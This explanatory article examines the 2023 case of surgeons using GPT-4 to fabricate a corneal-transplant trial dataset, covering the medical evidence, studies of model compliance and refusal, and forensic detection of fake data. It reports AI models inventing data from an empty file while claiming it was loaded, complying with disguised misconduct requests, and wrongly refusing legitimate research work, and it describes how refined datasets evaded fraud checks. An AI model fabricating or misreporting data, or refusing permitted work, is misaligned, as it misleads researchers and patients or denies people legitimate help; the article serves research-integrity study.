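# The fake keratoconus trial data made with GPT-4 (JAMA Ophthalmology, 2023)

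## What the researchers asked GPT-4 to make, and what it made

In November 2023 the eye surgeons Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare published a research letter in *JAMA Ophthalmology* about a fake clinical trial dataset. They had asked GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI then offered through ChatGPT, to make up the patients, and it produced records of 300 people whose results favoured one kind of corneal transplant over another. The surgeons openly said the data were false and presented them to demonstrate what the tool could do. This account of their letter is second-hand and draws on interviews with them, press reports and the notes of a researcher who obtained the dataset from them.

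### The disease and the two operations

Keratoconus is a disease in which the cornea, the clear surface at the front of the eye, becomes too thin to withstand the pressure inside the eye and bulges into a cone. This makes the patient short-sighted and blurs vision. The disease usually appears in the first two decades of life, affects both eyes and seldom progresses after the age of 35. Most patients manage with rigid contact lenses. About 10 to 15 per cent need a transplant, according to *Deep anterior lamellar keratoplasty versus penetrating keratoplasty for treating keratoconus*, a systematic review by Keane, Coster and colleagues (2014). A systematic review combines all the trials on one question, and treatment guidelines are often based on such reviews.

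Surgeons can choose between two transplants. Penetrating keratoplasty (PK) replaces the full thickness of the cornea and was the standard operation for advanced keratoconus for half a century. Deep anterior lamellar keratoplasty (DALK) replaces the front layers and keeps the patient's own innermost layer. The immune system often attacks that layer when it comes from a donor, so keeping the patient's own removes one cause of rejection. DALK is a more delicate operation because the surgeon has to separate very thin layers without tearing the one that stays.

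The fabricated trial compared the operations on two outcomes. The first, best-corrected visual acuity, is how sharply a patient sees with the best possible glasses or lenses. Researchers record it on the logMAR scale, where 0 is normal vision, higher numbers are worse, and each letter on the chart counts for 0.02. The second, topographic cylinder, measures in dioptres how unevenly the cornea curves in different directions, as read from a map of its surface. A large cylinder means strong astigmatism.

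### What real patients show

There is little genuine evidence to check the fabricated result against. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) compares the fake data with a real trial from 2010, in which 77 participants had similar results with either operation up to two years after surgery. The year and the number match a randomised controlled trial (a study that assigns patients to treatments by chance in order to compare them) that Javadi and colleagues ran in Iran. Keane and colleagues explain that the trial enrolled 81 people, but surgeons abandoned four of the 46 DALK operations for technical reasons and did not measure vision in those patients, which left 77.

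Among the remaining 77, the PK group averaged 0.15 logMAR once their stitches were out, and the DALK group averaged 0.03 higher, a letter and a half worse. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.01 better to 0.07 worse, so chance could easily account for the gap. In the only other randomised trial the reviewers found, with 30 participants, the DALK group did worse by about three letters, again within the range of chance. Neither trial found a difference in astigmatism. If anything, these small trials suggest that eyesight is slightly better after PK, the opposite of what GPT-4's data showed.

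Later studies have mostly agreed. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Clinical Outcomes of Penetrating Keratoplasty*, pooled 13 studies with 1,098 eyes and found no significant difference between DALK and penetrating keratoplasty in corrected acuity or topographic cylinder. Only three of the studies were randomised, and the reviewers rated ten at high risk of bias. They also cite two older meta-analyses that favoured DALK on acuity, though one included a single randomised trial and the other mixed keratoconus with other corneal diseases. Karimian, Hassanpour and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Anterior Lamellar Keratoplasty Versus Penetrating Keratoplasty in Keratoconus*, matched 67 patients from each group at a Tehran hospital and found a median acuity of 0.22 logMAR in both.

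Rejection, however, was less common after DALK than after PK. Keane and colleagues estimated that about 180 in every 1,000 PK patients would have at least one rejection episode, compared with 68 after DALK. In Karimian and colleagues' matched groups, 95 per cent of DALK patients and 75 per cent of PK patients were free of rejection after three years. Song and colleagues recommend DALK for this reason, even though it left eyes somewhat more short-sighted.

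The fabricated result was false in the sense that it came from no real patients, and publishing it as real would have been fraud even if DALK did give sharper sight. Its conclusion also lacked support on both outcomes it concerned. Pesquisa FAPESP says it is untrue that one operation is superior, but the evidence is too weak to establish that. Keane and colleagues rated the evidence on acuity as very low in quality, and two small trials that find no difference do not rule out a modest one. The fake data credited DALK with advantages nobody has established, alongside one it does seem to have. A surgeon who already preferred DALK because of concerns about rejection might have found such a trial quite easy to believe.

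### How a language model makes a table of patients

A language model on its own produces only text, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* explains. It can write a computer program, but somebody else has to run it. In March 2023 OpenAI began testing Code Interpreter, an add-on that let the model run programs in the Python language inside a sealed-off environment, and let users upload files and download the results. Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023) reported its release to subscribers in July, four months before the letter. Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter* confirms that it is the same feature as Advanced Data Analysis, the name under which the surgeons used it.

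To make up patients with such a tool, the user describes the columns of the table, such as age, sex, type of operation and visual acuity afterwards, and may add a range, average or spread for each. The model turns the description into a short program that calls a random-number generator once for every cell, so each patient gets an age within the stated range and a visual acuity scattered around the stated average. The program then writes the rows to a file. Because the program generates the rows, rather than the model writing them one by one, a table of several thousand patients takes hardly more effort than a table of 30.

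Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, show how much the output depends on what the user supplies. They asked GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, to generate data on 6,166 surgical patients and compared the result with a real hospital database of the same size. In their first attempt, they named 13 columns and gave no statistics. The table was complete and tidy, but half of the patients had diabetes, compared with one in ten in the real database, and the average weight was 97 kilograms instead of 62. The averages for age, height and weight were almost exactly halfway between the lowest and highest values in the table, as happens when a program treats every value in a range as equally likely.

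In the second attempt, Barr and colleagues gave GPT-4o averages, spreads, ranges and proportions from the real database. Twelve of the 13 columns then showed no statistically significant difference from the real ones. The exception was body mass index, which GPT-4o had calculated from each patient's height and weight. Most likely, it drew height and weight separately, so tall patients were no heavier than short ones. Separate draws with those averages and spreads would give a mean index of about 23.6, which matches the value in the paper (the real patients averaged 23.3). Barr and colleagues did not test for links between columns, which they name as a limitation.

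The program adds a treatment effect to such a table the same way it adds an average age. If the user wants one operation to look better, the program generates the two groups' visual acuity values around different averages. A statistical test then calculates how often a gap that large would turn up if both groups came from the same source. Because the program gave them different sources, the test will return a significant result with 300 rows and a large enough gap. The calculation is correct, but the data don't come from real patients.

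Generating synthetic data is not improper in itself. Barr and colleagues want synthetic records for teaching and for developing software without exposing anyone's medical history. Synthetic data becomes fabrication when someone presents it as real.

The case also differs from the better-known problem of chatbots inventing facts or references by mistake and stating them with confidence, because the three surgeons asked for false data. A more accurate model would help with such mistakes, but a more capable one would have served the surgeons better. The only protection on the model's side would have been a refusal, and refusals remain unreliable. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) found that eight newer models, when asked, identified 91 per cent of the most heavily disguised misconduct requests as misconduct, yet refused only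 about a third of them.

### The dataset and the request

The invented trial had 160 male and 140 female participants, some treated with PK and others with DALK, and the DALK patients did better on both vision and corneal shape. The most detailed description of the file comes from Wjst, who received it from the Italian team and examined it in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*. Each row listed an identification number, name, sex, age, eye treated, date of surgery, type of operation, cylinder, corrected acuity and any complications. Such records of each patient, rather than the averages printed in a paper, are called individual participant data. The file looked like a hospital department's spreadsheet, but examiners soon found faults, including names that did not match the patient's sex.

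Taloni told a trade journalist (Hanson, *AI’s data fakery is ‘scary’, but the problem is already huge*) that the team had read many accounts of attempts to generate entire manuscripts with AI and found the results impressive, if imperfect. "So we thought, why not create a data set from scratch," he said. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, Giannaccare told *Nature* that the aim was to show that the model can, within minutes, produce convincing results that have no real information behind them or even contradict the evidence.

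Taloni called the request "a simple prompt" while explaining to Hanson that a real fraudster would be unlikely to stop at one prompt and would have the model fix whatever looked wrong. "Simple" here most likely means a single request without rounds of correction. The request still had to specify what a trial of two types of corneal transplant records and which values each group should reach, and Hanson notes that the model compiled its database once it had the desired values. An eye surgeon can write that down quickly, but it would be much harder for someone who has never seen a corneal map, which affects how many people could repeat the exercise.

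### Earlier steps in 2023

The idea that ChatGPT might help invent data was already in print when the surgeons began. In March 2023 Cascella, Montomoli and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Feasibility of ChatGPT in Healthcare*, asked the chatbot to suggest ways of misusing it and then judged whether each would work. One was fabricating research data, which they tested by checking whether ChatGPT could write code, in any of several statistical languages, to generate a table of patients with a chosen death rate. Two computer scientists agreed that it could, though the user still had to run the code. Cascella and colleagues also gave ChatGPT an invented table and asked for a scientific abstract about it. The abstract was plausible, even though, as they stressed, ChatGPT could not carry out a statistical analysis. Within months, Advanced Data Analysis allowed ChatGPT to run code and do statistical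 analyses itself.

Other researchers also started with text. *AI-generated research paper fabrication and plagiarism in the scientific community* describes how ChatGPT wrote an abstract for a comparison of two arthritis drugs that nobody had carried out. When asked, ChatGPT added a line to the conclusion favouring one drug, although the invented findings had favoured the other.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Generate Fraudulent but Authentic-Looking Scientific Medical Articles*, published by Májovský, Černý and colleagues in May 2023, describes a complete paper written by ChatGPT. In about an hour, and without using their own expertise to correct it, the researchers had ChatGPT write up a made-up randomised trial of deep brain stimulation for depression. The article had 1,992 words, 17 references, tables and a data sheet for a chart. A neurosurgeon, a psychiatrist and a statistician reviewed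 it and found it convincing overall, but they also found that eight of the references were flawed, including four to works that do not exist, and that the averages in one table differed from those in the text.

That last error shows that the article had no dataset behind it. ChatGPT had written the averages as text without calculating them from patient records, so nothing kept the numbers consistent. A reader who asked for the records would have exposed the trial at once. Májovský and colleagues suggested that journals could guard against such fakes by requiring authors to submit their datasets, perhaps with verification by local authorities. Six months later, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare used GPT-4 to create a fake dataset.

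## How much it mattered, and whether AI makes fabrication easier

People disagreed about how much the fake dataset mattered, though nobody disputed that GPT-4 had produced it or that it had faults. Taloni and Giannaccare thought GPT-4 offered an easy new way to commit fraud, as did Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist and specialist in research integrity. Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester who examined the dataset for *Nature*, was less worried about AI, and Matthias Wjst thought *Nature*'s coverage was exaggerated.

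Commentators disagree about whether AI lets more people fabricate data, whether examiners can recognise the fabricated data, and whether anyone examines the data at all. Someone can be worried about one of these and not another. Wilkinson, for example, thought the GPT datasets were easy to catch, but he also told Hanson that most journals never run the checks that would catch them.

### The case for alarm

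Giannaccare stressed how quickly GPT-4 made the data. Inventing 300 patients by hand means typing some 3,000 values and keeping them roughly consistent, while GPT-4 needed only minutes. This speed matters even if each fake is mediocre, because one person can make many of them, and people who would never have done the work by hand may now be tempted. Bik argues in *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, a March 2026 *Nature* story reprinted by *Scientific American*, that with such powerful tools and such strong pressure to publish, some people will inevitably ask AI to help them invent results.

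Taloni accepted that the data would not withstand statistical scrutiny, but argued that a fraudster could have the model repair them with further prompts. If so, the faults in the surgeons' file are weak evidence of what a more persistent user could produce with the tool. Taloni expected a "tug of war" between fabricators and defences such as statistical tests and AI-trained software.

Plagiarism software can't detect newly generated patient data because it works by finding passages that match earlier publications, such as those a fraudster copied from another team's paper.

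### The case for doubt

Wjst objected mainly to how *Nature* presented the letter. The *Nature* news story included a prediction that the technique would make it "very easy for any researcher" to create fake measurements on nonexistent patients. In *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, Wjst called the story "largely misleading" and set out to prove that a credible dataset is much more complicated to make. A quickly written script turned up seven flaws. Wjst also pointed out that a real trial has an entry in a public registry, written procedures and a backup of the data, and that a commission investigating the fake trial would find none of these.

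The seven flaws show that one request to GPT-4 did not produce a credible trial, but not how hard it would be to make a better one, which is what Wjst wanted to prove. The missing paperwork is a stronger point because a language model cannot backdate an entry in a public registry, though this protects patients only if somebody looks for the entry. Wjst also noted that companies were already advertising synthetic data on Google, so GPT-4 was not the only source of invented records.

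Wilkinson had also asked people to generate trial data with GPT to see whether it would pass his checks. Every set he had examined by then was "pretty poor" and would fail "even modest scrutiny". Hanson does not report how many sets there were or how hard their makers had tried. Wilkinson also thought the attention to AI missed the larger problem that fabricated trials were already common without it.

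### Wilkinson's argument about skill

Wilkinson had another reason for doubt. He told Hanson that most people who commit fraud are "low-skill fabricators". To make convincing data, they would need to know what patterns real trial data contain, such as the link between patients' eyesight before and after an operation, which Wilkinson and Zewen Lu looked for in the surgeons' file and did not find. On this argument, ChatGPT produces only what the user describes, and fabricators who lack this knowledge gain little from it because "they don't know how to prompt Chat-GPT to have it either".

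This is a good reply to Taloni, because a fraudster must notice a fault before asking for a correction, and noticing it takes the same knowledge as avoiding it. Still, each step of the argument is open to question.

Wilkinson's claim that most fabricators have little skill can only be based on those who were caught, and skilled fabricators are the least likely to be caught. He may well be right, but the known cases would look much the same if he were wrong.

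Fabricators also may not need convincing data. If fraud was already common before generative AI, and people with little skill commit most of it, then journals have been publishing poor fakes for years. A tool that produced more fakes would still add to the problem, even if they were no better than the old ones.

The tools of 2023 built only what the user described, and Barr and colleagues' two attempts with GPT-4o showed that this remained true for some time afterwards. Newer models fill in far more by themselves. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) tested seven models as research agents that could run code, handle files and write a report without a person guiding every step. In three of the 33 tasks, the data file contained no data. One such file, meant for readings from industrial machines, had only nine column headings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded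 2,400 rows from this file. Without being told what the readings should look like, the model gave consistent figures for vibration, temperature and speed, applied the thresholds of an international standard, and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that were not in the file.

A model that can do this can presumably also supply some of the statistical knowledge that Wilkinson's fabricators lack. If so, the user no longer has to know how real data behave, and the argument loses a step it depends on. This is only an inference, since Yang and colleagues were testing honesty, and readings that look right in a report might still fail a forensic check. A proper test would ask people without statistical training to fabricate a trial, give only half of them a model, and have examiners judge the results without knowing who had used it. No published study seems to have done this.

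AI probably helps some fabricators more than others. Someone who knows statistics and can program could simulate a trial long before ChatGPT and now saves a few hours. Someone who knows nothing about a disease may still struggle to tell whether the model's trial makes medical sense. AI is likely to help clinicians most if they know what a trial in their field records and which results colleagues would believe, but cannot write code. The surgeons' request drew on that kind of knowledge, which a great many doctors have.

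Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that people can end up with fabricated data they never wanted. Given an empty file, all seven models generated synthetic data instead of stopping, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. When the researchers removed the instructions that pressed the models to finish, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6 to 3.2 per cent, but the models made up data just as often. Because the researchers designed the tasks to have no honest solution, these rates do not show how often this happens in ordinary research. Even so, a scientist who hands an analysis to such an agent and does not check its work could publish invented data in good faith.

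### Whether models agree to help

A deliberate fabricator needs a model that will comply. GPT-4 did so in 2023, and several teams have since tested its successors and competitors.

In January 2026 Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded the preprint repository arXiv, posted results from a test of 13 models. The requests fell into five classes, ranging from an amateur's innocent question about where to post a theory to deliberate fraud, according to Scientific American. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when the simulated user asked only once. In longer exchanges, every model eventually helped with at least some requests, either by doing the work or by giving information the user could act on. The Claude models were the most resistant, and versions of xAI's Grok and early versions of GPT did worst.

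Every model helped with something, but this result is limited because some of the requests were not malicious, and giving useful information falls short of producing a finished dataset. The ranking should also be read with some caution, because Alemi and Ginsparg left most of the design and running of the test to Claude Code, an Anthropic product, and Anthropic's models ranked best.

In a similar test, Anthropic used a stricter measure, counting only the cases in which a model began to produce content for potentially fraudulent use, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 did so for one prompt out of 90, while Grok-3 did so for more than 30 per cent, according to Scientific American. With so few prompts, the true rate for Opus 4.6 could be as high as 6 per cent. Another Claude model judged the responses.

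A much larger test, *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), produced less reassuring results. It gave 16 models 270 research scenarios, each in five versions, and collected 21,600 answers. Four versions asked for help with misconduct, some more openly than others, and the fifth asked for something honest. On average, the models refused 79 per cent of the most open requests for misconduct but only 28 per cent of the most disguised. They refused requests involving the mistreatment of human and animal subjects more often than requests for fabrication, which was among the weaker categories. Newer models generally refused more often than older ones, but the gap between open and disguised requests remained.

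Meguimtsop and Acuna tested eight of the models with the same 1,350 prompts and found that they recognised 91 per cent of the most disguised requests as misconduct. This counts against the explanation that the models helped because they didn't notice what the requests were for. Across all the misconduct requests that a model had identified, compliance ranged from 5.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 72.5 per cent for GPT-4o. However, the models judged the requests and responded to them in separate exchanges, so they may not have registered the problem while they were helping. They also labelled about one in four of the honest requests as misconduct, so the 91 per cent rate seems to reflect a readiness to suspect misconduct more than sharp judgement.

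Neither study shows how good a fake these models could produce. SciIntBench limited nearly all answers to 400 tokens, or about 300 words, which is too short for a table of 300 patients, and it did not test models that can run code. A model that refuses to fabricate data in conversation may also still do so in other settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least likely to comply of the eight models in Meguimtsop and Acuna's study, but the same model invented the machine readings.

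A chatbot's operator can easily add some of this reluctance with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed ahead of every conversation. Meguimtsop and Acuna tested two. One told the model to assess whether a request would assist misconduct before responding, and this raised refusals of misconduct requests from 58 to 87 per cent. The other set out ten principles of responsible research and raised them to 86 per cent. Wrongful refusals of honest requests rose from 2 per cent to 6 and 4 per cent respectively. The effect varied a good deal between models. With the first prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2's refusals of the most disguised requests rose from 8.5 to 86 per cent, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose only from 5.6 to 31 per cent. Anyone can also download Llama and run their own copy with whatever system prompt they choose.

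The newest model tested in either study dates from March 2026, and there is little evidence on models released later that year. Meguimtsop and Acuna did use a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, to reword 200 of the misconduct requests, and it declined 40 of them, even though the researchers were studying misconduct in order to prevent it.

### Why refusal has a limit

Mistakes of that kind are hard to avoid, because an honest request for invented patients can be identical to a dishonest one. Teachers and software developers need invented patients, and so do statisticians, who routinely simulate a trial in advance to work out how many participants it needs. Wilkinson needed people to generate fake trials with GPT so that he could test his checks. A model that refused all such requests would have refused both his helpers and the three surgeons.

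Models struggle to tell misconduct from legitimate work even when the request contains the deciding fact. For *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote 18 pairs of tasks in which a single detail separates the two. Removing samples from an analysis, for instance, is acceptable if the laboratory notebook records that they were contaminated, but it is misconduct if they merely spoil the result. Eighteen versions of current models answered multiple-choice questions about the tasks and averaged about 75 points out of 100 on both the misconduct tasks and the legitimate ones.

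The researchers then added messages that pressured the model without changing the facts. Personal appeals from a senior scientist lowered the average to 69 on the misconduct tasks and 65 on the legitimate ones. Anonymous notices from the institution's system hardly affected the average on the misconduct tasks but lowered it to 61 on the legitimate ones, mostly because models refused legitimate work. Greater suspicion therefore makes models less useful to honest researchers. Meguimtsop and colleagues found the same trade-off in SciIntBench, where no model was both the most resistant to disguised misconduct and the most helpful with honest requests.

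A request for simulated patient data may not show whether the data will be used for fraud. Someone may present the data as real only weeks later, in a manuscript that is never shown to the model. The model can prompt the user to explain what the data are for, but it cannot verify the answer. Even if models reliably refused such requests, anyone able to program the simulation could still fabricate the data without one.

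## Whether examiners can tell that the data are fake

Two examinations of the 2023 dataset appeared within about a month of the surgeons' letter, and both found clear faults. Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu carried out the first at *Nature*'s request, using techniques that are common in screening trial data, according to Hanson. They found that some patients' names did not match their recorded sex, too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and eye measurements taken before surgery did not correlate with those taken afterwards.

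Pesquisa FAPESP reports that Wilkinson and Lu found these inconsistencies only after a thorough examination, and that Wilkinson called such data "at least superficially plausible". He also told Hanson that GPT datasets would fail even modest scrutiny. These statements seem to conflict but can both be true, because someone scrolling through the file could easily miss faults that an examiner would find quickly by counting.

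Wjst published the second examination, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, on 9 December 2023. The seven flaws he listed were:

- The file had no missing values at all.
- Some identification numbers appeared twice, with "double eyes" that he called nonsense.
- Names and sex did not match.
- The ages had an odd distribution, with many patients aged exactly 17.
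- Some operations took place at weekends, and the dates were unevenly spread over the study.
- Corrected visual acuity had only five different values.
- In two of the measurements, some digits occurred too often in second or third place.

Wjst also looked at how the columns related to one another and saw no major flaws, though he noted that he was not an ophthalmologist. The complications for each operation looked right to him.

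All these checks need the individual participant data. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of forensic methods in psychology, separates tools that examine raw data from tools that examine summary statistics, such as the averages printed in a paper. One tool for summary statistics, the GRIM test, checks whether an average is arithmetically possible. If 25 patients give their ages in whole years, the average must be a multiple of 0.04, so a printed average of 31.43 must be wrong. Such a test might catch an article like the one Májovský and colleagues had ChatGPT write, which had no patient records behind its averages, but it would not catch averages that a program had correctly calculated from 300 invented patients. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a limitation of several such tools.

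### Why the faults arise

A program that fills each column separately leaves out the connections between them. If it picks names without using the sex column, some of the men will have women's names. The three examples below show how an examiner can test for such faults in a file of 300 patients. Only the number of patients comes from the surgeons' file, and the other figures are illustrative.

Hospitals usually schedule planned operations such as corneal transplants on working days. If a program picked the dates at random, two in seven operations, or about 86 of 300, would fall on a weekend, and the number would rarely differ from that by more than 15. A hospital that operates only on weekdays would have none, so this check is powerful if the examiner knows the local working week. In Iran, for example, where surgeons ran the larger of the two real trials, Sunday is an ordinary working day.

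The check on ages is less secure. If every final digit were equally common, about 60 of the 300 ages would end in 7 or 8, with a standard error (the typical variation by chance) of about seven. A count of 90 would be more than four standard errors too high, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 datasets. But the final digits of real ages may not be evenly spread, especially in a disease that mainly affects young adults. If a trial enrolled patients evenly between the ages of 17 and 38, six of the 22 possible ages would end in 7 or 8, so the expected count would be 82 and a count of 90 would be unremarkable. The many 17-year-olds Wjst noticed would add to the ages ending in 7, so he and Wilkinson may have partly found the same fault.

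Wilkinson treated the lack of correlation between measurements before and after surgery as a sign of fabrication, but Wjst wrote that he did not expect a high correlation for visual acuity. Wjst's view is reasonable, since the operation replaces most or all of the cornea that was blurring the patient's vision. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. If the true correlation were 0.5, a sample of 300 patients would almost never show a value below 0.1. If it were 0.2, about one sample in 25 would, and if it were 0.1, about half would. The strength of this check therefore depends on how closely the two measurements are related in real patients. Wjst wrote that a true clinical dataset would be very helpful for comparison.

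Some of the other flaws Wjst found also have innocent explanations. For example, measuring acuity letter by letter should give many different values, but a clinic that records only whole lines, each 0.1 logMAR, would have just five values for patients between 0 and 0.4.

Real data can have no missing values once someone has prepared them for analysis, so Wjst went too far in calling such a file impossible in real life. Barr and colleagues left out the columns of their real hospital database that had gaps, along with 130 patients who lacked a risk rating, which left 6,166 complete records. For *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) started with 26,637 hospital records, of which 12,130 were complete and eligible. A complete file is still a good reason to ask for the original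 records, which a genuine research team should be able to produce.

### When the averages match real patients

Barr and colleagues' comparison shows which faults remain in the fake data when a user knows the statistics of real patients. They took the real records from VitalDB, an open database of people who had non-cardiac surgery at Seoul National University Hospital in 2016 and 2017.

GPT-4o made its first table without any statistics, and a doctor would have rejected it almost at once. In the table, 1,174 patients (19 per cent) were in class 5 of the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale, which is for people who are not expected to survive without the operation, while the real database had no patients in that class. Half of the invented patients also received a blood transfusion during surgery, compared with 5 per cent of the real ones.

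The second table matched the real data in 12 of 13 columns, but this is less impressive than it sounds. One of the 12 was the case number, which ran from 1 to 6,166 in both tables. For the other 11, the researchers gave GPT-4o the averages or proportions and then tested whether its table reproduced them, which any program that followed the figures should do. They counted a column as matching if the test found no significant difference, which does not establish that the values were distributed alike.

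Models also differ in how closely their data match the statistics they are given. Momosaki and colleagues gave three models summary statistics on hip-fracture patients and asked each for 1,000 records. One model's data differed from those statistics by an average of 0.164 standard deviations, and another's by 0.027.

Errors may well remain in the relationships between columns, which Barr and colleagues did not test. Ten patients in their second table were in class 6, which is reserved for brain-dead organ donors. If GPT-4o assigned the type of operation independently of class, most of the ten would be listed for operations such as bowel or stomach surgery. An examiner with medical knowledge could find this error by sorting the table, but not by comparing averages.

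### The 2025 follow-up

The three surgeons and six colleagues, including Wjst, later tested whether more carefully faked data could pass as real. In *Fighting AI with AI*, a post on his blog Science Surf, Wjst linked the new study to recognising fraud like that of Surgisphere, a company that supplied unverifiable hospital data for two Covid-19 papers retracted in 2020.

For *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025), Taloni, Coco and colleagues invented three clinical studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease. In November 2024 they had GPT-4o make 12 datasets for these studies. They ran 304 tests on the datasets, and 103 (33.9 per cent) found signs of fabrication. Mismatched names and weekend visits accounted for 12 each, so probably every dataset had both. The tests also found 12 very weak correlations between variables,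 nine errors in calculating age and seven cases of repetitive final digits. GPT-4o was newer than the model the surgeons had used in 2023, but it made many of the same mistakes.

The team then built a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own standing instructions, and used it to make 12 refined datasets. This time only 14 of 304 tests (4.6 per cent) found signs of fabrication, and four datasets passed as authentic. The "29.3% fewer" signs reported in the abstract is the drop in percentage points, from 33.9 to 4.6 per cent. The number of signs fell from 103 to 14, or by about 86 per cent.

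Taloni and colleagues give a confidence interval of 23.5 to 35.1 points for the difference. A standard formula that treats all 304 tests as independent gives the same interval. But each dataset went through about 25 tests, and one badly made column can fail several of them, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

The team built the refined datasets to avoid the faults found in the first round of tests, then judged them with the same analysis. Good results were therefore to be expected, and an examiner using different tests might have caught the four datasets that passed. But fabricators can also read about published tests, so the study reasonably represents a well-informed fraudster facing an examiner who uses only familiar methods. Mo and colleagues expect fabricators to adapt in this way as such tests become routine, which would make any single kind of check less useful.

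Even with this advantage, eight of the 12 refined datasets had suspicious distributions or other problems. With so few datasets, the true share that would pass could be anywhere from about 10 to 65 per cent. Igiogbe (2026), in *Can AI learn to fake a clinical trial?*, adds that the datasets were deliberately simple and that the model had human help in distributing the variables. A real trial may record dozens of measurements at several hospitals, so a fabricator would have many more relationships between variables to get right.

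Scimex's press summary, *Fake medical datasets created by ChatGPT are pretty hard to spot*, concludes that such datasets are easy to make. But the 12 unrefined datasets were not hard to spot, and the people who improved them had already done a forensic analysis and knew its results. This fits Wilkinson's argument that convincing fabrication takes knowledge most fraudsters lack. However, the experts needed to put their knowledge into the custom GPT only once. Someone who obtained a similar tool could benefit from that knowledge without having it, so Wilkinson's argument is less reassuring than it was in 2023.

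### How often genuine data would fail

A test for fabrication is useful only if genuine data usually pass it. Taloni and colleagues' abstract mentions no real datasets for comparison, so it does not establish how often the tests would flag genuine data. A significance test with the usual 5 per cent threshold flags one in 20 results by chance. If all 304 tests had been of this kind, about 15 would have flagged genuine data, compared with the 14 that flagged the refined fakes. The comparison is rough because some of the tests, such as comparing names with sex, work differently, but it suggests that a count of 14 might not distinguish the refined datasets from real ones.

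False alarms matter more when most datasets are genuine. As a made-up example, suppose a journal receives 1,000 datasets, of which 50 are fabricated, and its checks flag two thirds of the fabricated datasets and one in ten of the genuine ones. The journal would flag about 33 fabricated datasets and 95 genuine ones, so nearly three out of four flagged datasets would be genuine. A journal would need to know the real figures before treating a failed check as proof of fabrication.

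*TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) compared fabricated papers with genuine ones, though in computer science. The researchers collected 1,012 recent papers about language processing and had GPT-4o write 976 on similar topics, reporting experiments that nobody had run. GPT-4o imitated the headings of results tables well but the numbers less well. Their detector therefore uses a language model to measure how predictable the headings and the numbers are, and treats a large gap between the two as a sign of fabrication. Given one genuine and one fabricated paper at random, it would rate the fabricated one as more suspicious 98.7 per cent of the time. With papers from the newer GPT-5.2, this fell to 88.3 per cent. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables without seeing the rest of the papers scored 66 per cent on the same measure, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

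The detector works on printed results, so these rates do not apply to patient records. Still, the drop with GPT-5.2 suggests that a similar tool for clinical trials, if trained on one model's fakes, may work less well on the next model's.

Before the era of chatbots, a human fabricator made some of the mistakes that examiners later found in AI-generated data. The Second European Stroke Prevention Study recruited 7,040 patients at 60 centres between 1989 and 1995. A neurologist at a Dutch centre reported 438 participants, but a court confirmed that at least 349 of them had never taken part. Igiogbe recounts that some follow-up assessments fell on weekends, which the study prohibited, and that blood pressure varied too little between patients and from one visit to the next.

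In 2021 researchers ran 838 statistical tests on each of the 60 centres without knowing which one was fraudulent. The fraudulent centre, which was Dutch, ranked as the second most unusual, and the software would have flagged it in May 1991, 13 months before the investigators became suspicious. But a legitimate centre scored even higher because its patients were unusually old and had complex medical problems, so an investigator who relied on the score alone would have accused the wrong doctors first.

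This method also needs other centres for comparison, so, as Mo and colleagues note, it cannot help with a trial run at a single hospital. The stroke study's investigators eventually confirmed the fraud with evidence from outside the database. The centre's blood samples were a mixture taken from just a few people, and nearly all the supposed participants investigators interviewed said they had never enrolled.

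## Whether anyone examines the data before they reach patients

The faults in the surgeons' file were in the individual participant data, which readers of a published trial rarely see. Forensic analysis protects patients only if someone obtains a trial's data at that level and checks them.

### What one journal found when it asked

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, assessed the 526 randomised controlled trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020, before ChatGPT existed. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), he reports finding false data in 67 of the 153 trials for which he had individual participant data (44 per cent), but in only six of the other 373 (2 per cent).

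"False" covered tables copied from other papers, repeated blocks of rows, impossible values and wrong calculations, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data would have led to retraction had they come to light after publication. By that standard, 40 of the 153 trials with patient records were zombies (26 per cent), compared with three of the 373 without (1 per cent). He used the label where he thought the authors had compromised science "by lying or being incompetent", so the 26 per cent is one editor's judgement of which trials could not be trusted, not a count of frauds. Later papers have missed this distinction. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* describes the 26 per cent as "entirely fabricated", and Mo and colleagues also call these data fabricated.

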